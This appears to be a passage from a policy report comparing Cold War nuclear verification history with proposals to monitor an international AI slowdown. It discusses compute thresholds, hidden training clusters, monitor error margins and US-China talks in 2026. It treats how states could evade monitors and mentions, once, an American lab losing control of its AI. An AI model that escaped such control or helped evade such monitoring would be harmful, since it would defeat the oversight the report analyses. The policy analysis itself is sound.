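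The negotiators got stuck on underground tests, because a seismograph could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. American officials wanted inspectors to visit some of the places where suspicious tremors had started, but did not expect to check them all. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, says that a limited number of visits each year would "deter or detect" violations. The Soviet Union replied that each country's own instruments were good enough.

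In the early 1960s the usual American demand was 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such tremors a year. By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three visits and Washington was asking for seven, though Kennedy would have considered six or even five. If inspectors had picked tremors at random, and if every visit to a test site had produced proof, the numbers would have worked out like this:

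| Visits a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 90% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |

Suppose a 20 percent chance of detection was enough to deter the Soviet Union, as in the earlier example of a penalty four times the gain. Then either three or seven visits would have deterred a series of ten tests, but neither would have deterred a single test. If deterrence took a 50 percent chance, seven visits would have deterred the series but three would not. Seismologists could not say which percentage was right, and War on the Rocks argues that each side's number of visits was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept.

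Both governments also had objections that better seismographs would not have removed. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, and Britain had a similar fear about its own weakness in 1932. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the verification would work, but they also wanted to keep testing, which they considered essential to American superiority.

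In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground nuclear tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that this removed the need for inspectors, and the final talks took only 12 days. Each side could detect the banned tests with high confidence from outside the other's territory. The treaty therefore supports the sceptics, since the governments banned only the tests they could check. The drawback was that underground testing became routine.

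Some of those underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders, arguably in breach of the treaty. American instruments picked up debris from a Soviet test in January 1965, and the Soviet ambassador denied that any had left the country. In 1970 a leak from an American test reached Canada. The monitoring had worked, but the United States in particular did not want a public dispute that might turn people against all testing. According to the National Security Archive (2013), one American official described the result as a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep quiet.

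Monitoring improved after 1963. The Joint Chiefs had made better detection a condition of their support, and the United States helped Britain plan new stations in countries including Mauritius and Fiji.

### The argument over muffled explosions

A country can weaken the seismic signal of an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. How much this would help a country cheat depends on the geology and on whether its engineers can build a suitable cavity, contain the radioactivity and hide the work.

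Gallagher (2003), in *The Politics of Verification*, a history of the test ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton, finds that American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debates in ways that hindered agreement. Daley, in War on the Rocks, draws on this history and uses the example of decoupling, which means muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a complete ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult decoupling would be and what a country would lose if it were caught. Both sides had scientific arguments, but science could not settle how much risk was acceptable.

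Officials in the Eisenhower administration disagreed with senators along the same lines. Secretary of State Christian Herter was willing to accept an "imperfect" system if it discouraged cheating, while conservative Republicans insisted on an ironclad one, a word a journalist also used about an AI pause in 2026. New American data then suggested that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about telling tests from earthquakes. The data proved misleading, but by then they had made the negotiations harder.

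Politics affected the reading of evidence too. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground tests. The physicist David Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that in 1987 six American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably broken the limit. The answer depended on how to estimate explosive power from seismic signals that had passed through Soviet rock. President Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviets with a "likely" violation. Measurements at the Soviet test site in 1988 showed that the conversion from signal to explosive power was wrong, and President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Van der Vink and Paine's *The politics of verification* (1993) argues that opponents of a test ban misrepresented uncertainties in the monitoring as a fatal flaw.

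The argument has continued since the Cold War. In February 2026 a senior American official accused China of using decoupling to hide a nuclear test in 2020. According to Batool's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, the organisation that runs the global monitoring network replied that it had detected no such event. Because decoupling is meant to avoid detection, that reply cannot rule out a hidden test.

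People who doubt AI monitoring today may be sincere, and some of the weaknesses they point to are real. Daley suggests making their doubts testable. Researchers would agree in advance on what a cheater can do, disclose who pays them, repeat each other's experiments and publish the range of uncertainty. Sceptics would then have to say how large a violation the monitors must catch, and how often.

### SALT I and "adequate" verification

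By 1972 satellites could photograph missile silos. That year the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements, which limited missile launchers and defences against missiles. The Soviet Union had refused inspections for fear of espionage, so each side relied on its own satellites and other remote instruments, which the agreements call "national technical means". They also promised not to interfere with each other's instruments or hide forbidden activity from them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, and they took complaints to a joint commission.

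Satellites could count launchers but could not see how many warheads a missile carried. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, as the Heritage Foundation points out, and both countries went on to fit more warheads to each missile. A ban on missiles with multiple warheads might have prevented this, but demanding better verification was a convenient way to avoid one. President Nixon had told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban, and his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets would almost certainly refuse inspection.

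Each side later accused the other of violations, most of them minor. The clearest violation was a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which broke the treaty on missile defences. Hafemeister judges that the radar would have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

Nixon asked for an agreement that was "adequately verifiable". Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, this meant that American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, and would do so in time for the United States to respond. Carter's Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, thought the Soviets were in a "double bind", because cheating on a small scale would gain them nothing worth the political risk, and the Americans would see large-scale cheating in time.

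Experts found this standard easier to accept than the public did. Verification of one proposed ban on making bomb material would have counted as adequate even if monitors could miss secret production each year equal to 1 percent of the American stockpile, enough for about 1,000 nuclear weapons. Brown expected any president who called that adequate to end up on the front page of the *New York Times*. When a senator asked whether Brown's wife would be happy to hear that he was "adequately faithful", Brown said it would depend on the alternative. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, had made the same point about the test ban, arguing that the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one.

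Some critics wanted proof that the Soviets were hiding nothing. One of them liked to say, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." SIPRI observes that this is true by definition, so no evidence could answer it. Anyone who takes premise 3 literally has a similar problem. Even if a monitor survives every attack engineers try, they cannot show that no government will ever think of another.

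### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, also opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons completely but provides no routine way to check compliance. Satellites were of little use for verifying the ban, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing.

The Soviet Union also signed but secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Chayes (2006) notes that the outbreak remained a mystery until relations between the two countries improved, and Russia did not admit the cause until 1992.

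This is the sceptics' best case. A government joined a ban, broke it on a huge scale and faced almost no consequences. Even an accident that killed people in a large city did not produce proof that other governments could act on, and later talks on adding inspections failed. But the convention shows what can happen with no verification, and a slowdown that began with inspectors, chip counts and power meters would have much more.

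### What the inspectors in Iraq missed

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For readers interested in AI, the best account of how well this worked is Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

From the early 1970s, inspectors checked that nuclear material was still where each country said it was. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared site. It inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how long a country would need to turn the material into a bomb. The response window follows the same reasoning. No country is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under these inspections.

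Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret sites in pursuit of a nuclear bomb, and the inspectors failed to notice. Iraq ran part of its programme in buildings next to the ones the inspectors were visiting. Other governments learned how close it had come to a weapon only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

The negotiators had known about this gap. Baker collects several explanations for why they left it open. They expected national intelligence agencies to find any secret sites, thought most countries could not master the technology alone, and believed governments would never accept inspectors with wider powers.

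After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, governments accepted stricter inspections. The IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as testing surfaces for traces of nuclear material, and it drew up an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit almost any suspicious place in a country. Baker knows of no country that has built a secret plant for making nuclear material while under the protocol, though inspectors found traces of undeclared work in Iran. But few governments have tested the new system, and each country has to ratify the protocol separately. For 2021, the IAEA could not yet rule out undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 countries where the protocol was in force.

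Both sides of the AI dispute can use this history. A sceptic can say that Iraq nearly got a bomb under inspection, and that the world found out by chance, because Saddam Hussein started a war. A supporter can say that the flawed system gave governments something to repair, and that no member of the treaty has built a nuclear weapon while still belonging to it. (North Korea announced its withdrawal first.) The gap should worry both sides, because Koopmanschap and Barten found the same one in proposals for AI.

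### INF, START and "effective" verification

Reagan's officials thought "adequate" verification was too weak a standard and replaced it with "effective" verification, which put more emphasis on inspectors. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, allowed inspectors to visit declared missile sites at short notice. It also allowed up to 30 American monitors at a time to live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and check what left it.

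Reagan's arms adviser Paul Nitze told a Senate committee that nobody could search the whole Soviet Union. Missiles might remain hidden, he said, and "no verification regime" could rule this out, according to Belcher's report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (1988). But a secret force large enough to matter would be expensive and risky to keep. The Americans could detect test flights, and without them the Soviets would gradually stop trusting their own missiles. Former CIA director William Colby told the same committee that the Soviets could hide several missiles but not an effective force, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

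Nitze considered verification effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This was nearly the same test that the previous three administrations had called adequate. Reagan's officials demanded far more intrusive checks, but they did not require monitors to detect every violation.

In 1992, during hearings on the START I treaty, Secretary of State James Baker added a second requirement, that verification should also reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, calls the two requirements together the closest thing to an official American standard. Gleason (2024) confirms that American policy still does not require verification to be perfect. Mittelsteadt (2021), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,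 adopts Nitze's definition for AI while assuming that a determined government could deceive the monitors.

The INF Treaty soon tested this standard. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, including all 654 of its declared SS-20s, the type that had most worried Western Europe. But it had not declared 72 shorter-range SS-23 missiles that it had supplied to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. American officials learned of them in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. They concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. Still, the 72 missiles equaled only about 4 percent of the number it had destroyed, and the treaty survived.

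A more serious violation came later, after the treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), the United States became aware after 2010 that Russia was breaking the treaty. It publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but Russia kept the missile, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The Journal says that the end of inspections had left the treaty vulnerable. That may be true, but the inspectors had visited only declared sites and might have missed the new missile too. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, mainly because of remote instruments.

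START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range nuclear weapons, though either side could suspend most verification in a crisis to move its forces out of danger. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed another treaty, SORT, with no verification of its own. American intelligence agencies said they could not confidently verify SORT once START I expired, but they expected Russia to comply because it could not easily afford a larger arsenal.

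### What Baker concludes for AI

Baker considers a kind of AI agreement that would set rules for training runs on very large numbers of chips. The chips would have built-in features to help inspectors, such as a log that nobody could secretly alter. Baker then asks whether the main objections that governments raised to nuclear inspections would be harder to overcome for AI.

Governments might want to keep the locations of their data centres secret, but nearly all of them have told the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Cost is another concern. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost governments no more than nuclear inspections do. Officials also have no precedent or legal authority for inspecting AI.

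Baker concludes that governments could manage these difficulties, as they have managed others of this size, if they prepare in two ways. They would need to develop secure and affordable ways of checking chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete verification system early, flexible enough to close its gaps quickly when governments become more willing. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected every declared plant in a country, and the superpowers tried out inspections on medium-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones.

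The first preparation is one the sceptics call for, and repeated failures of chip security show that it is far from finished. The second goes against their advice to wait. Baker also warns that governments may be less willing to accept costly checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they do not yet consider AI equally dangerous.

Governments can do much of the technical work before they reach an agreement. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that worked on detecting nuclear tests, spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. By 1985 it was planning to share data from more than 50 seismic stations over a network that already carried weather reports. The treaty's monitoring system now has about 300 stations and has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

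But the treaty has still not entered into force, even though good monitoring is now in place, because several countries whose approval it needs have not ratified it. Daley thinks AI researchers could begin joint tests in the same way, but in short cycles, since nobody can spend 20 years preparing to monitor a technology that changes every few months.

### Where the comparison fails

Nitze's argument about hidden missiles depended on the missiles being physical objects. Missiles age and need crews, and an army that cannot test-fire them will come to doubt that they work. A government can test a hidden AI model on the computers that trained it and copy it in minutes, and the model will work just as well in ten years. American inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy its missiles, but an inspector who watches a government delete a model cannot be sure that no other copies remain.

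Nuclear inspectors also have more time to correct their mistakes. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Critics think the true amount is lower, but that amount does not shrink every year, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI system does. Governments took years to agree on stronger inspections after Iraq's programme was discovered, and a limit on AI training could become useless in that time.

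However, there are far fewer advanced chip factories than uranium mines. Governments that began tracking the chips early would have an advantage the IAEA never had.

The largest difference is how much a state might gain by cheating. Brown's double bind worked because each superpower already had thousands of warheads, so a few hundred more would not have let either win a war. Daley points out that some of these treaties depended on both sides accepting their vulnerability to each other. If a lead in AI could end that vulnerability for one side, cheating too small to detect might still be worth the risk.

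The size of violation that matters also depends on what the agreement allows. Ford argues that if China had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, material for another 30 would not entirely upset the balance, but material for one or two could matter a great deal in a country that had none. A mild AI slowdown is like the first case and a complete pause is like the second, so monitors would have to catch much smaller violations under a pause to meet Nitze's standard.

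## What should come first: better monitoring, limits at home, or an agreement?

Under a mild slowdown, laboratories would give up only their riskiest work, so monitors would have to distinguish it from the rest. Under a full pause, monitoring of declared sites could be much cruder, because almost any large training run would break the rules. People who want different slowdowns therefore disagree about what governments should do first.

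### Build the monitoring first

IFP puts technology first because it wants a narrow slowdown. The US government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If a company did any of that research, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers or making AI safer. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

A rule like this would be hard to check in another country, because automated AI research and customers' requests both use inference. IFP accepts that governments could reach reliable agreements today, but expects that this would require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It warns that without better tools, pacing AI "could become a euphemism for pausing it".

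IFP's proposed consortium would bring together AI companies, philanthropists and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI. It would first decide what the tools must be able to show, and by when. It would then provide hardware for researchers to experiment on and try to break, since a good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. It would award prizes to teams that solved narrow problems, such as using power readings to work out what kind of job a chip is doing. Finally, it would build a fully verifiable data centre to test whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost.

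To deal with a state that cheats, IFP would test the equipment by attacking it before anyone depends on it, and have American intelligence agencies look for undeclared chips. IFP also thinks rapid progress might push governments into a deal before the tools are ready, in which case the agencies would have to do much of the checking. So even the leading technology-first plan allows for an agreement that starts without the technology.

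Better monitoring could easily come too late. IFP cites estimates by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. Harack and colleagues thought a sturdy system for regulating what data centres compute would take one to three years of intense work. If that work started in early 2027, the system would be ready between 2028 and 2030. IFP wants to gain time by tightening export controls to extend the American lead. That might help against a Chinese laboratory, but it wouldn't help if an American one lost control of its own AI in the meantime.

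### Sign first, and allow less

MIRI's researchers would accept the pause that IFP hopes to avoid. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they write that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. If governments wait, it could become less adequate, because AI chips may spread, more firms may learn to make them, and AI may start to speed up its own development.

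The draft sorts training runs by size. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column shows how long 16 would take to complete a run of each size, under the assumptions this report has used for other sites.

| Size of training run (calculations) | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days |
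| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than 5 years |

The two rules fit together well because a small company could own a few chips without ever being inspected, but could not use them to reach the banned size in any reasonable time.

Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips at monitored sites, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Engineers would meanwhile develop tamper-resistant monitoring features for the chips. As these improved, owners could use their chips for more purposes and with fewer inspections. MIRI's plan thus includes much of the same research as IFP's, but with the restrictions already in force. Because the restrictions would come first, every company with idle chips would have a reason to pay for the research.

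The low limits let the treaty work with crude monitoring. An engineer who can't tell exactly how much a bridge will bear posts a limit far below the best guess. A treaty can do the same if

legal limit × largest overshoot that monitors could miss ≤ smallest dangerous training run

Suppose that training becomes dangerous at 10^26 calculations, and that monitors might fail to notice a run 100 times larger than the host claims. The limit then has to be 10^24. If better devices could catch any run more than twice the legal size, the limit could rise to 5 × 10^25. Companies could then do training runs 50 times as large with no more danger than before. They have to give up those runs when monitoring is less precise.

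Nobody knows at what size the danger begins, and MIRI gives this as one reason for caution. Setting the limit too low would sacrifice useful technology, but setting it too high might, in MIRI's view, lose everything. Another reason for caution is that better algorithms shrink the margin. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year (the illustrative rate used earlier), a hundredfold margin lasts a little over four years. If it falls to a tenth, the margin lasts two. The draft therefore also restricts research and lets the parties change the thresholds.

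The margin protects less against hidden sites. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s, with no inspectors present, could pass the legal limit in three days. It would still need about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 calculations, which gives the other side some time to find it. But a secret project could build on existing models that are already above the limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

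To deal with a government that cheats, the draft provides for challenge inspections, intelligence gathering, sanctions, export controls and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the forbidden project. The two countries would lead an executive council, but each could also use its own intelligence services to check the other.

MIRI acknowledges that the treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. The treaty would forbid anyone to train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which was near the frontier in 2025. MIRI also admits that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and responds by proposing a staged plan that builds up to the full agreement. It believes that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty's drawbacks, but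 a government that puts the chance much lower has little reason to sign.

### Declare large training runs without limiting them

The pact Daley proposes in War on the Rocks would require much less. The United States and China would only have to declare their large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them.

National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for access to the site. The parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

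Each country would give the other advance warning of its training runs and get the same in return. If the rules required 30 days' notice and a training run took 100 days, the other side would hear of a new model more than four months before it existed, instead of on the day of its release or after its first use. Governments that fear surprise prepare for the worst, which is expensive. Daley thinks the pact makes sense if these preparations cost more than secrecy is worth.

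This modesty makes cheating easier to deter. Under a pause, a government that cheats can gain a lead over a rival that has stopped, but under Daley's pact it could do the same training run openly, so hiding the run gains it only surprise. If surprise is worth a quarter of what the government would lose by being caught, the deterrence condition requires only a 20 percent chance of detection. But the penalties would probably be mild too. Daley mentions stricter inspections and the loss of market access, and a government that expected a decisive lead would not care much about either.

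The obvious objection is that the pact does not slow AI development. It might even speed it up, if the United States learned of a huge Chinese training run and started a bigger one in response. Daley acknowledges that disclosure can reassure or destabilise, depending on how decisive the two sides expect the race to be.

The warning would also miss some advances, because developers can make a model more capable by giving it more computing time when it answers, with no new training run to declare. Daley calls training compute a feasible but not permanent warning sign, so the parties would have to keep changing what they monitored. The pact would still leave them with chip inventories, a joint secretariat and some experience of disputes, all of which a later limit would need.

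### Slow down at home first

A government can limit its own companies without any new verification technology, because it can take them to court. IFP makes this point but worries that limiting only American companies would put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. The two main arguments for starting with domestic limits address this concern differently.

In September, Amodei proposed starting inside the companies. Each would give lasting, employee-level access to a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and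 on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Coordination with authoritarian governments would come last.

Amodei thinks that delaying critical levels of AI capability by even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger, if the time were spent making models safe. He also thinks such a delay would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks.

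The first step has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord has recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. He now wants a US law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

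Embedded evaluators would have some of the access that foreign inspectors would get under whole-lab inspection, but they work for the company that invited them. Their reports could reassure an American regulator, but Beijing would have no obvious reason to believe an American evaluator's account of an American company. Amodei's plan puts nobody inside a Chinese company until its last step. Until then, the plan depends on export controls to keep China from overtaking the United States.

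In December 2026, the website ChinaTalk published the fullest answer to the fear of being overtaken. Its analysis puts Chinese laboratories about six or seven months behind the American ones and argues that much of their progress depends on following closely. They train on the answers of American models (a practice called distillation), copy methods that others have proved, and buy data more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another, and estimates that without it the Chinese laboratories would be 13 or 14 months behind.

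These figures draw on work by IFP, which estimated that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation seems to cut that lead by about half. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. By this rough rule, American laboratories would lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half their computing power, and six and a half months, about their whole current lead, if they gave up three quarters. They might still stay slightly ahead, because the Chinese laboratories would have less to copy as the gap closed.

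ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring companies to test finished models for longer before releasing them. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or widen. As ChinaTalk says, delaying releases is not pacing. The companies would keep building models and could use them for their own AI research, which is what worried the employees who signed the July letter.

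Other evidence supports the same answer to the main question. MIRI's draft assumes that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In Gan's main example, closing a six-month gap took 12 months. But all these estimates depend on how much China gains by copying, and there is little data on that. American companies have also started to hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects them to find ways around it. If these defences keep working, China will fall further behind whether or not the United States slows down.

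A slowdown at home therefore avoids the problem of a cheating state for a while, because China has no agreement to break. The United States would need to know only how close the Chinese laboratories were, which is easier to find out than whether they are hiding anything from inspectors. But when the American lead runs out, the United States has to speed up again or reach an agreement with China, and the agreement will need monitoring that the limits at home did not. A six-month slowdown would be long enough to test some monitoring equipment, but probably not to finish it.

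### Threaten China's trade

Every proposal that ends in an agreement assumes that China would want one. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States should be ready to sharply restrict trade with China to bring about a mutual slowdown.

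Suppose racing is worth 5 to the Chinese government, and a deal that fixes China in second place is worth 3. China refuses the deal. If the United States threatens restrictions that would reduce the value of racing by 4, racing is worth only 1, and China signs.

The threat of restrictions has to last as long as the deal. Without it, China would go back to racing if caught cheating and get a payoff of 5, so it would lose nothing by trying. With the restrictions as a penalty, it gets 1 if caught, 3 if it complies and at least 5 if it cheats successfully. By cheating, it could then gain at least 2 or lose 2, so monitors would need at least a 50 percent chance of catching it. The threat makes deterrence possible, but a government that signed under pressure still has a strong motive to cheat, so better monitoring would be worth having.

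China can also hurt the United States. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, President Trump backed down from the 2025 trade war after massive and effective Chinese retaliation. Beijing might reasonably expect retaliation to work again. The United States could instead make a deal more attractive by letting China catch up, as Plan A does. But a smaller US lead would give inspectors less time to find a violation.

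### Where the two governments stand in December 2026

Neither government has adopted any of these plans. On 8 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whom Washington had chosen to lead its side of the AI talks, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the remark and concludes from it that Chinese cooperation could change the American position.

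In a post that many observers took for Beijing's terms, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked the United States to separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition. It also said Washington must first show that its rules bind American companies, for example by subjecting them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this second demand, because it has already restricted the release of models by Anthropic and OpenAI. That seems generous, since the framework behind those restrictions is secret and the audits that an Illinois law requires do not begin until 2028. Embedded evaluators might meet the demand better, which is a reason to start at home that does not depend on the size of the American lead.

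The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to produce an emergency line for AI incidents, a shared definition of a genuine threat, a working group on pacing, a promise to publish safety research, and a joint statement by the two presidents. When Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, China and the United States agreed to set up the emergency line and established a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November. The official Chinese list of results, in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains no limit on AI development and no plan to verify one.

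The Chinese government lists the talks as the AI Dialogue, but the White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue and says the leaders agreed to use that term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the summit but valued the working groups it set up.

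Bessent said before the next meeting that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, in what The Korea Times had taken to be the promised November exchange. Afterwards Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored. BigGo Finance's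 *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider understanding on AI safety. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) goes less far, with Xi calling for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

The rivalry over chips continued throughout. Three days before the presidents met, the United States issued a rule against overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and China objected. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. A Taiwanese analyst quoted in that article thinks Xi aimed to "keep dragging things out and keep talking" at the year's three summits. A fourth meeting is expected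 in Miami in December, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The two countries have so far agreed to less than Daley's pact would require. A government can use the emergency line to report an incident, but nobody would check whether it had reported every incident. Washington is closer to those who want to keep the American lead first, and Beijing objects to the chip controls that this involves. Work on verification is most likely to begin in the talks on testing methods, and IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare that work.

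### Does weak monitoring get stronger?

Every plan that starts before the monitoring technology is ready depends on improving the monitoring later. Arms control has a mixed record of doing this. Nuclear inspections became much stricter after Iraq exposed their weakness, but the ban on biological weapons never gained inspectors. Two cases can't establish a tendency, but they suggest that a monitoring system is easier to strengthen when it already has staff, rules and a budget.

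It also helps if governments do not have to ratify each change separately, as they had to for the stricter nuclear inspections. MIRI's draft requires only a few parties to approve a change, so that its council can adjust the rules quickly. But with only the United States and China on the council at first, either could presumably block a change that would expose its own cheating.

The opposite danger is false confidence. Weak monitoring misleads a government that hears "no violations found" and does not ask how hard a violation would have been to find. Suppose American officials think there is a 10 percent chance that China has a secret project, and inspectors then report finding nothing. If the inspectors would have had a 20 percent chance of finding a project if one existed, the officials should lower their estimate only to about 8 percent. If the inspectors would have had an 80 percent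 chance, the officials should lower it to about 2 percent.

The remedy is to test how well the monitoring works. IFP's competition to break mock agreements would show how often cheating goes undetected. Daley wants agencies, laboratories and chipmakers to test what each system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Such tests could start separately in each country or among unofficial experts.

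The harm from false confidence depends on what a government stops doing because of it. Under Daley's pact, both countries would still be developing AI, so a country that missed a secret training run could still respond. Under MIRI's treaty, the honest country would have stopped large training runs, so a secret project it missed could overtake it. If the United States slowed down alone, it would assume that China was still working at full speed, so a report of no secret projects would not give it false confidence. Weak monitoring is therefore safest in the plans that slow AI down least or that ask nothing of China.

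The emergency line gives the two governments an easy first way to test each other's reporting. Some incidents become public anyway, as OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face did. When the next one does, each government can compare the news reports with what the other told it and when.
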